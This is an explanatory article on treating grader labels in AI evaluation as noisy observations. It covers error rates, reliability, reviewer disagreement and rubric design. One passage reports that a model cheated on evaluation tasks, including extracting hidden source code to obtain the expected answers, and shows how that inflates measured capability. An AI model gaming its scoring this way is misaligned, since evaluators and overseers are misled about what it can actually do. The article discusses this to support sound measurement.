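# Grader labels as noisy observations: measuring the reliability of human and automated judgements in AI evaluation and keeping reviewer disagreement

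## What a grader's label is and why it is treated as a noisy observation

To evaluate an AI system, developers and researchers collect its outputs and have a grader judge each one. The grader may be a human reviewer, a language model, a trained classifier or a test program. A label is the grader's verdict or score for one output on one occasion, and the headline figure of an evaluation is usually an average of labels. A grader may miss a mistake, object to a sound answer, or give a different verdict when it judges the same output again. Instruments in other sciences have the same faults, and the standard statistical approach is to treat each reading as a noisy observation of some quantity (here, the target), estimate the size and kind of error, and allow for it in the final result.

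The approach comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual observers' error rates from patient records even when nobody knows the true answer. In the same decade, epidemiologists worked out how common a disease was from imperfect diagnostic tests. Machine-learning researchers adopted the medical models in the 2000s, when they began buying labels from crowds of online workers whose accuracy varied widely. Language models became common graders from 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers and reported over 80% agreement with people. On the first question of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and two people agreed with each other 81%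 of the time. With ties counted, these figures fell to 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%.

### Kinds of grader and what they emit

A label can take several forms. The simplest is a binary verdict, such as "contains a false claim" or "does not", or a test program's pass or fail. A score places the output on a scale. A preference records which of two outputs the grader judged better, but not whether either is good. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to act as a grader, can produce all of these. Zheng and colleagues described LLM judges that compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution in the prompt.

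Commercial tools offer similar graders. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* include one that sorts text into named categories and converts the category into pass or fail, one that returns a number between 0 and 1, and a string check that passes or fails an output by exact or pattern matching. OpenAI has offered graders that return a value from 0 to 1 to allow partial credit, but it is now deprecating them.

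The form of a label affects what an evaluator can conclude from it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 questions, each with two good answers, and asked for 50 pairwise verdicts per question and 50 separate scores per answer. The models still favored one answer in pairwise comparisons, even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, with no statistically significant difference overall.

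Test programs can also mislabel answers, even though they apply a fixed rule and have no opinions, because the rule can be wrong for the job. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, cite a standard rule-based program for checking answers against a reference solution. It was right 66.95% of the time on a benchmark where half the answers were correct, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Its errors would recur on every run, and most were on answers algebraically equivalent to the reference but written differently.

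### The observation model

The running example is an invented evaluation. A company has 2,000 outputs from its assistant: 1,000 coding answers, 600 customer-support replies and 400 pieces of medical advice. An automated grader labels each output for whether it contains a false claim. In each category, 100 outputs also have a label from a human reviewer, called the reference label because the company tests the grader against it. The 300 outputs with both labels are the calibration set. It covers a tenth of the coding answers and a quarter of the medical ones, so a figure pooled over all 300 describes a different mix of work from the full 2,000.

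*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the usual LLM-judge workflow as a classical measurement-error problem. In this workflow, only the judge labels a large set of items, while both the judge and people label a small set.

Write Z for the true state of an output, with Z = 1 if it contains a false claim and Z = 0 if it does not. Nobody observes Z directly. What the company has is L, the grader's label, with L = 1 if the grader flags the output. The connection between them is the probability of L given Z, and for a yes-or-no label two numbers describe it completely:

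- Sensitivity, P(L = 1 | Z = 1), is the share of truly positive outputs that the grader labels positive.
- Specificity, P(L = 0 | Z = 0), is the share of truly negative outputs that the grader labels negative.

"Positive" here means having the property the grader is looking for, which in this case is bad. The convention varies between papers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses 1 for a failure, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 for a correct answer. Its sensitivity is therefore what the running example calls specificity.

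Precision runs in the opposite direction. It is P(Z = 1 | L = 1), the share of the grader's positive labels that are right, and it depends on how common bad outputs are as well as on the grader. Take a separate set of 1,000 outputs of which 100 are bad, and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
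| Good outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 180 outputs, and half of the flags are wrong. Its precision is therefore 0.50, even though it is right 90% of the time on good and bad outputs alike. Good outputs are nine times as numerous as bad ones, so wrongly flagging 10% of the good outputs produces as many flags as correctly flagging 90% of the bad ones. Overall accuracy does not show this problem, because the grader scores 90% and a grader that never flagged anything would score the same.

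The raw rate is off as well. An evaluator who simply counted flags would report that 18% of outputs are bad, when the truth is 10%. In general, if θ is the true share of bad outputs,

P(L = 1) = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

which here gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when θ lies below a certain point and too low when it lies above. That point is (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates, or 0.5 for this grader. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were bad, the grader would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, and the raw rate of 50% would be exactly right because the misses and the false alarms cancel. Correction formulas, a later subject, run this equation backwards.

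Both error rates belong to a grader version, meaning the exact combination of model weights, prompt, rubric (the written instructions that say which outputs get which label), settings and scoring code, so they can change even when the named model stays the same. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers to ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders. Under the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had produced independently. If wrong answers count as the positives, changing the prompt alone raised GPT-4's sensitivity from 30% to 85%, a large difference, though each prompt was tested in only 20 trials.

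Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tried, which covered ten questions and two judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures a judge's validity, its resistance to known biases, the independence of its errors from those of other judges, and how well its protocol can be audited, rather than using a single accuracy score.

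The model should also include the task category, for a similar reason. A grader that catches a call to a non-existent function in a coding answer may miss a wrong dosage. The full expression is therefore the probability of L given Z, the grader version and the category. The company in the running example needs a sensitivity and a specificity for each of its three categories.

### Random and systematic error

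Random error is chance variation around the grader's average behaviour. Systematic error is the gap between that average and the truth. The distinction matters because only random error shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

The worked example contains both. The grader flags 180 outputs on average, but the count varies by chance from run to run, typically by nine or ten outputs (about one percentage point) if its errors on different outputs are independent. With 100,000 outputs, the typical variation falls to a tenth of a point. The gap between 18% and 10% remains, so the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Mistakes scattered at random across a dataset of binary labels cancel out only when false alarms and misses are equally numerous.

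LLM judges' verdicts vary considerably from run to run, at least on hard comparisons. Yagubyan found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority, and for 28% of questions the figure exceeded 20%. This was a stress test that used answer pairs deliberately close in quality and small judge models from one company. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the variation may be due to order rather than chance.

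A judge that scores too generously is a clear example of systematic error. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open-weight models score 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored answers on average 23 points higher than the people did. Scoring another thousand answers of the same kind would not remove that gap. Chen and colleagues mention a subtler pattern, in which LLM judges give homogenised judgements and avoid the extreme categories. The average can then look reasonable while the best and worst outputs are hidden.

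Asking a judge several times about the same output and averaging the results removes less error than averaging independent labels would, because repeated labels tend to repeat the same mistake. If ρ is the correlation between two labels of one output, then N labels carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Zhang and Martinez collected ten labels per item from seven open-weight models and found values of ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 on the balanced part of their benchmark. Ten labels therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and since the formula levels off at 1/ρ, no number of repeats would have carried more information than two independent labels. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the exact values may not hold for larger ones.

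Whether an error counts as random depends partly on what the evaluator is averaging over. If a judge misreads an answer the same way every time, the error is systematic for that answer. If the judge also misreads other answers in unrelated ways, raising some scores and lowering others, the misreadings behave like random error across the dataset.

### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same label again under the same conditions, and valid if that label is right. A bathroom scale that always reads half a kilo too heavy is reliable but not valid, and some LLM judges make similarly consistent errors.

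Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. They measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. A judge indifferent to order picks the first position half the time, and position bias is the distance from one half. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect repetition, but a position bias of 0.192, meaning it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge can be both reliable and biased because one that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. This weakness is far from universal, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of 0.004 in the same tests.

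Tiwari's results also show that a model can score answers consistently and still agree poorly with people. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score on all three readings of an answer 97.3% of the time, yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human average. This is weak evidence about current judges, since the model is old and small and the answers came from an instruction-tuned GPT-2.

Even a reliability figure may reflect the responses being graded more than the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistent a set of yes-or-no items are with one another. The paper applies it to a judge that checks responses against a list of rubric elements. In one case the coefficient was a mediocre 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have produced the same value on the same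 responses, because the choice of responses largely determined it.

Validity is harder to measure than reliability because it requires a reference to compare with, which in practice is a human label with its own errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's measured sensitivity then describes agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 100 bad ones, suppose the automated grader is perfect, while the human reviewer catches every bad output but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The reviewer flags 145 outputs and the grader flags only the 100 bad ones, so the grader's measured sensitivity is 100 out of 145, or 69%, entirely because of the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer's error rates are known, and the two graders' errors are independent given Z, the grader's true rates can be calculated. Lee and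 colleagues make the simpler assumption that human disagreement is absent or that a protocol fixed in advance has resolved it.

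## Deciding what the label should estimate, and whether disagreement is error or information

The evaluator must decide what a label should estimate before anyone can call a reviewer's label wrong. The target may be a fact, the verdict of competent experts, or the spread of opinion in a population. This choice determines who should review and what disagreement between reviewers means.

### Three possible targets

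The company in the running example could ask a question of each kind. "Does this coding answer call a function that the library does not contain?" is a question of fact. Anyone can check the answer against the library's documentation, so if two reviewers disagree, one of them is wrong, and checking again will usually show which.

The question "Is this medical advice safe for the patient who asked?" calls for expert judgement. No document contains the answer, so the best available standard is what competent clinicians conclude after reading the case carefully. A layperson who disagrees with a clinician is probably wrong. But if two clinicians disagree, one of them may have overlooked something, or the profession may have no settled view, and the company then has to specify whose judgement counts.

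"Do customers find this support reply condescending?" is a question about the spread of opinion among customers. If 30% of them do, then 30% is the correct answer, and a reviewer who finds the reply condescending has made no mistake. The main danger is sampling too few reviewers, or reviewers who are unlike the customers.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses how far people agree to decide whether a task has a single true label. A single true label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" Agreement is only a rough guide, though, because people can agree on a falsehood or disagree about a fact that is hard to work out.

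The company wants to know whether an output contains a false claim, and the answer sometimes depends on interpretation as well as fact. Suppose a support reply promises a refund "within a few days", refunds take eight days, and one reviewer calls the promise false while another calls it loosely worded. Checking the refund records won't settle the disagreement, so the rubric needs a rule for such cases.

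Such a labelling convention can decide a headline result. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

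The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure estimates what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success estimates what it achieves by any means that gets past the scoring. Discarding the runs with cheating skews the data toward tasks where the model cheated less, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

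### Why reviewers disagree

Disagreement has at least five sources, and each calls for a different response. The examples below are invented.

| Source | Example | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reviewer reads "50 mg" as "500 mg" | Have someone rate the output again |
| Missing information | The reviewer cannot see the customer's earlier message | Add the context and collect new labels |
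| Ambiguous output | "Take it with the other tablet if needed" has two readings | Keep both labels, with the reading behind each |
| Vague rubric | No rule covers a statement that was true until last year | Rewrite the rule and relabel |
| Differing values | One reviewer welcomes blunt advice that another finds harmful | Keep the spread of labels |

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found several of these sources in a single dataset, DICES 350, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

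Some reviewers had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the written policy did not settle either case, so the reviewers' reading was defensible. Groups of reviewers also differed. In one conversation, college-educated reviewers judged a suggestion of tea for a cough unsafe, as possible medical advice, while reviewers with less schooling judged it safe. The rules are approximations, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that education caused the difference.

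They also point out that vague wording and differing values are hard to separate. Their example is a policy that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies this policy has to choose somebody's understanding of those words. Rewriting a rubric can therefore raise agreement by requiring some reviewers to set aside their own view. That may be right for a company that needs a consistent policy, but it doesn't show that those reviewers were wrong.

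Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express part of this as a formula. Let Y be the label that reviewer i gives item j on occasion t. Then

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the item's true label, β_j is error that comes from the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the reviewer's stable tendency and σ_ijt is a momentary slip. A reviewer without medical knowledge who twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures illustrates ρ. A reviewer who accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth on one occasion and rejects it on the next illustrates σ.

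Under this formula, an evaluator who collects one label per reviewer per item cannot tell a slip from a settled opinion about that item, so some reviewers need to label some items twice. The evaluator also cannot separate μ from β using labels alone. If an item misleads all the reviewers in the same direction, they will agree and be wrong, and only outside evidence about the item can reveal the error.

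Chew and colleagues also give a second version, in which the true label can differ between reviewers. A reviewer then makes an error when their label differs from their own considered view, so two reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. This version suits the question about condescending replies but would make no sense for the one about missing functions.

### The case for one gold label

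A gold label is a single label per item that evaluators treat as the truth, usually after a majority vote or adjudication. The most practical argument for it is that someone has to make a decision. A company either lets its assistant give a piece of medical advice or blocks it, and a report that 60% of reviewers found the advice safe doesn't settle which to do. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) observes that people mostly use human labels to train, evaluate or judge models. Those uses need one target per item, so the signal that reviewers share is what matters. Even modest agreement, if clearly above chance, shows that such a signal exists.

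A second argument is that much disagreement comes from carelessness. In an experiment described in full below, four annotators reviewed 1,933 explanations they had written for their own labels at least a month earlier. They stood by 1,712 and withdrew the other 11%. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, and each had spent about 26 hours labelling 500 items. Workers with less training and less time will probably do worse. An evaluator who keeps every label also keeps these mistakes and treats them as real opinions.

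Better instructions can also greatly reduce disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied a political science task in which coders decide whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. With the first codebook (the field's term for a rubric), three human coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A revised codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases raised alpha to 0.64 on the same texts.

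Some of that rise may come from familiarity, because the three coders were researchers who had written the new codebook and had already labelled the texts once. Language models had neither advantage, yet most of the recent ones also agreed better with the coders under the new rules. Two of the smallest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions. On this task, at least, much of the apparent difference of opinion came from a badly specified question.

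### The case for keeping the disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that annotation projects had inherited an outdated ideal of one correct answer. They proposed collecting many people's judgements of the same sentence and using the pattern to measure the range of reasonable interpretations. They also made the much stronger claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement and consensus. The case for keeping disagreement is better without that claim, because some facts, such as whether a library contains a function, do not depend on a consensus of reviewers.

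The more persuasive evidence comes from attempts to remove disagreement. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) studied natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If disagreement came mainly from occasional slips, one answer should stand out as more people rate an item, and if it came from missing information, extra context should reduce it. The disagreement very often persisted despite more ratings and more context. Plank reports that the study found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. She proposes the term "human label variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" suggests that the two answers cannot both be right.

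A majority vote hides how much reviewers disagreed. An item gets the same gold label whether 51 of 100 reviewers chose that label or all 100 did. An automated grader loses as many points for agreeing with the other 49 as for contradicting all 100. A human reviewer among the 49 would lose the same points, so without the individual labels an evaluator cannot tell what score a good grader should reach.

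Majority voting may also override some groups' judgements more than others'. Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups with the overall majority in DICES and found that most groups had distinctive rules identifying conversations they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not reflect those objections. In a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the usual practice treats human disagreement as technical noise and falls into a "consensus trap".

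Much of this dispute comes from arguments about different stages of the work. The company needs a verdict at the end, as the argument from decisions shows, but it has reason to keep the individual labels because it can compute a verdict from them later and can't recover them from a verdict. This holds even where the target is a fact, since storing labels costs almost nothing. Collecting several labels per item is expensive, and when documentation can settle the question, the money is better spent on checking it.

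The dispute is over how much labels still vary after the evaluator has removed careless errors and fixed the rubric. If they vary very little, a single gold label loses almost no information. If careful graders with good instructions still disagree, the result should include the spread of their labels, and a later section explains how to score a grader against that spread. To find out which case applies, the evaluator needs a way to tell errors from considered differences in judgement.

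### How to tell error from variation

Vote counts alone can't show whether a label is an error, because a rare label can be right and several annotators can make the same mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead asked the annotators to judge the reasons given for each label. Four annotators first labelled 500 natural language inference items, giving an item more than one label if they wished and writing a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month after that round ended, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for an item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

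The researchers then counted a label as an error only if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it. If even one of them did, the label stood, so an item could keep two or three valid labels.

In one item, the premise was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second sentence was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the premise gives only a lower limit. A third chose "contradiction" because the text mentions cents and not $5. The fourth chose "follows" but gave barely any reason. In the second round, all four annotators rejected the explanation for "follows", including the one who wrote it. The third annotator also withdrew "contradiction", although two colleagues still found it acceptable. Both labels were errors by the strict definition, but "contradiction" would have survived if a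 majority of colleagues had decided.

The annotators produced 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, counting each label once per item. Self-checking left 749, so 129 labels, or about 15%, were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 items (37.6%). Since 129 rejected labels can't account for errors in 188 items, this figure must include items where one annotator withdrew an explanation but the label stayed because another annotator still supported it.

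Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the self-check, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that most colleagues accepted. Deleting labels that people reject is bound to improve agreement, so we can learn little from the rise itself. But items still had an average of 1.50 valid labels after the self-check, down from 1.76, and 1.28 under the colleagues' stricter judgement. Carelessness therefore explained some of the original disagreement, but much of it remained unexplained.

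These percentages do not carry over to ordinary data, because researchers had deliberately built the collection from cases with divided labels. An annotator who reads three colleagues' explanations may also give way to them without having been wrong. Someone who is confidently mistaken passes the check, so it is unsuitable as the only test for a question of fact. Oesterling and colleagues add that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision, so an explanation may be a justification made up afterwards. Asking for the explanation during labelling, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, reduces that risk but probably does not remove it.

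The procedure is also slow. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. At that rate, the company's 300 calibration outputs would take about 100 hours in total. It would make more sense to use the procedure only on outputs where the reviewers disagree, and to ask reviewers from the start to mark every label they consider reasonable, which the next section covers.

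Cheaper signals are less accurate at finding errors, though some help in deciding which labels to recheck. The researchers ranked the labels by how likely each was to be an error and scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when real errors are near the top. A random order scored 14.7%. Vote counts from 100 crowd workers scored 32.5%, while those from the four trained annotators scored 40.8%. The colleagues' second-round judgements scored 46.5%, the highest of the human signals. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, scored 31.3%, though it is now several generations old.

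### Automated graders on the items that divide people

Automated graders agree less with humans on tasks where humans agree less with each other, as we would expect if human disagreement marks hard or ambiguous items. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models and the three human coders the same codebooks for tasks from 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts per study. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the humans' alpha averaged 0.61, and agreement between the humans and each model except Mistral 7B ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

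The pattern also holds for individual texts. The researchers set one coder aside, checked whether the other two agreed, and compared the models' labels with those of the held-out coder. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the held-out coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they did not. Because the labels were binary, the held-out coder always created a two-to-one majority when the other two disagreed. The 66% is therefore how often the models matched that majority, compared with 50% for random guessing.

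The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. On a scale from 0, when all 13 models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly, their disagreement rose from 0.075 where the human coders were unanimous to 0.250 where the coders split, which is about what two dissenters out of 13 would produce.

Conversation data give a similar result. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, built a dataset named UPHELD, in which five people rated each candidate reply to a scripted dialogue. They compared an LLM judge with the most popular human label:

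| Human agreement | Judge giving yes or no | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Three or four agree | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Only two agree | 0.755 | 0.34 |

The fall from the first row to the second is large for both kinds of judge. The last row is harder to interpret for the yes-or-no judge. Five yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so the last row presumably comes from ratings on scales with more than two points, and the further drop from 0.80 to 0.755 deserves less weight. Some decline is inevitable because the winning label is a less reliable standard when few people chose it. Subasic and colleagues treat human disagreement as a measure of an item's difficulty.

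A grader can do worse on divisive items without its answers varying much more. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had four models name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment, and compared the spread of their answers with the spread among human annotators. The gap between the two distributions widened as the humans agreed less. The models' answers varied only slightly more on comments where people's did, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.24. Each comment had only three to five human labels, which measure spread crudely and would weaken any correlation, but a small model trained on the same dataset reached 0.47. Running one general-purpose model many times is therefore a poor substitute for asking many people, at least with the four fairly small models in this test.

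Nakamura and colleagues conclude from their results that when a model disagrees with a human label, the model is not necessarily wrong, and that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. The first conclusion is sound. The second depends on the comparison group, three doctoral students who were not trained on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

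Shared difficulty also doesn't prove that both answers are reasonable. A trick arithmetic question divides people and may well divide models, but it has only one correct answer. Models learn from human writing and could pick up common human misreadings from it. The codebook experiment is stronger evidence of ambiguity because changing the instructions changed the level of agreement, but it covered only one task. Someone still has to examine the competing answers to each item and decide whether each can be defended.

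Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to report an average when some items have no single right label. They count every ambiguous item first as negative and then as positive, and report the range. If 10 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 20 of the other 90 are positive, the share of positives lies between 20% and 30%. Disagreement between models can help estimate how many ambiguous texts a large collection contains, but people must first examine a random sample and mark a text as ambiguous whenever they cannot rule out a defensible alternative. Marking a clear text as ambiguous only widens the range unnecessarily, whereas missing an ambiguous one makes the range too narrow.

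## Collecting human judgements so that disagreement can be measured

An evaluator who collects only one label per output cannot measure how much reviewers disagree, so the evaluator has to plan for disagreement before labelling starts. The evaluator first chooses the population of reviewers, then writes and pilots the rubric. Several reviewers then label each output independently, and some outputs go to the same reviewer twice. Reviewers discuss their labels only after the evaluator has saved the independent ones.

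### Choosing the reviewers

Even when the target calls for a particular kind of reviewer, such as clinicians or customers, the company in the running example still has to decide which ones to hire, and that choice can change many labels.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measures how often crowd workers and experts give different labels in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. On 2,885 of them, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 similar comparisons from the MT-Bench data, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

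These figures probably overstate how much the groups differ, because two pairs of people from the same group would also disagree sometimes. Suppose 15% of a group prefers answer B and the rest prefer A. If two random pairs from that group are each unanimous, they choose opposite winners about 6% of the time. If 30% prefer B, the figure is 26%. Jha reports no such comparison within a group, although the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all comparisons. Over the full dataset, the share of opposite winners also ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for handling split pairs.

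The rankings were much more stable. In both datasets the six models finished in the same order whichever group supplied the labels, partly because reversals in opposite directions cancel in an average and partly because the models were fairly far apart. When the group changed, the shifts in models' win rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, while four of the five gaps between neighbouring models in MultiPref were at least 2.5 points. The fifth was 0.8 points, and that pair had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated probability rises to 86%, and with twenty it exceeds 99.9%. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, and six models are too few to test this assumption well.

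The shifts in win rate are better evidence of a real difference between the groups than the item-level figures. If the models appeared equally often, each was in about 3,500 comparisons, and chance variation between reviewers would produce shifts with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

An automated grader's measured agreement with people also depends on which people the evaluator hired. Jha tested three open-weight LLM judges on pairs of responses. Where a judge gave the same verdict with the pair in either order, it agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 points across the three judges. The cause is unknown. Differences between reviewers other than expertise can also matter. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found differences in agreement between American and Indian reviewers, between men and women, and between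 two recruitment pools.

The company should therefore report whom it hired and keep each person's labels separate. Jha tried to include two more datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2, but could not because only one person had rated each PRISM conversation and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no reviewer identities.

### Piloting the rubric

A pilot exposes vague rules while they are still easy to change. The company might give three reviewers the same 30 outputs, ten from each category, and ask them to give each output a label, a one-sentence reason and a note of anything the rubric left unclear. It can then sort the disagreements by source, as described in the previous section, and rewrite the rules that caused them.

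The company should test the revised rubric on new outputs, because reviewers who have just argued over the old ones will remember the answers. It should leave the pilot outputs out of the calibration set for the same reason. It should stop rewriting the rubric once reviewers on both sides of each remaining disagreement can use the rubric to defend their judgements.

### One answer or every reasonable answer

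The pilot should also settle how to ask the question. A forced-choice question requires the reviewer to select one option, while a response-set question asks for every option the reviewer considers reasonable. A reviewer who sees both readings of the support reply promising a refund "within a few days" must pick "false" or "not false" under forced choice, but can mark both in a response set.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what forced choice hides. Their model of how reviewers arrive at a single answer is

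O = F(Eθ*).

The symbols describe one item and a population of reviewers:

- θ* lists the share of reviewers who would endorse each response set if they worked carefully. It represents their real views, and it is the quantity that the evaluator wants.
- E is a table of error probabilities. It gives the chance that a reviewer whose careful answer is one response set reports another, for example by overlooking a second reading.
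- F is a table of choice probabilities. It gives the chance that a reviewer with a particular response set picks each single option when forced to choose.
- O lists the share of reviewers who pick each single option, which is all that a forced-choice question records.

Suppose half the reviewers of the refund reply consider both labels reasonable. One in ten of these reviewers overlooks the "false" reading, and the rest, who see both readings, pick "false" one time in five.

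| Response set | Careful view (θ*) | After slips (Eθ*) | Of these, share picking "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "false" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Only "not false" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The share who pick "false" is 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.29. A second reply would produce the same share if 29% of reviewers accepted only "false", 71% accepted only "not false", and none made slips. Yet 70% of reviewers consider "false" reasonable for the first reply, and only 29% do for the second. Hiring more reviewers would not reveal this difference, because their forced choices would only give a more precise estimate of the same 29%.

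The same loss of information can make a good judge score badly. An LLM judge might share the reviewers' careful views of the first reply exactly, but pick "false" four times in five when both labels are reasonable. It would then answer "false" 60% of the time. Majority voting would give "false" for the judge and "not false" for the reviewers, so a standard agreement score would count an error even though the judge and the reviewers accept the same readings.

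### How the question changes which judge an evaluator selects

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. Judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34%, based on five models and one toxicity dataset.

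"Worse" here refers to how well the selected judge does a later job, either content filtering or prevalence estimation. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to block, and its score is the share of outputs on which its decision matches the human population's. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how common a property is, and its score is the gap between its estimate and the one based on human response sets. Both jobs need a threshold, such as treating an output as toxic when at least half of the reviewers include "toxic" in their response sets. The 31% is the largest gap reported, and the abstract does not link it to either job.

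In a draft from August 2025, Guerdan and colleagues asked each of eight judges every question ten times in each format. They then estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also accept the positive one. In the refund example, this figure is 0.36 / 0.71, or about 0.51, for the human reviewers. It varied widely among the judges, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries.

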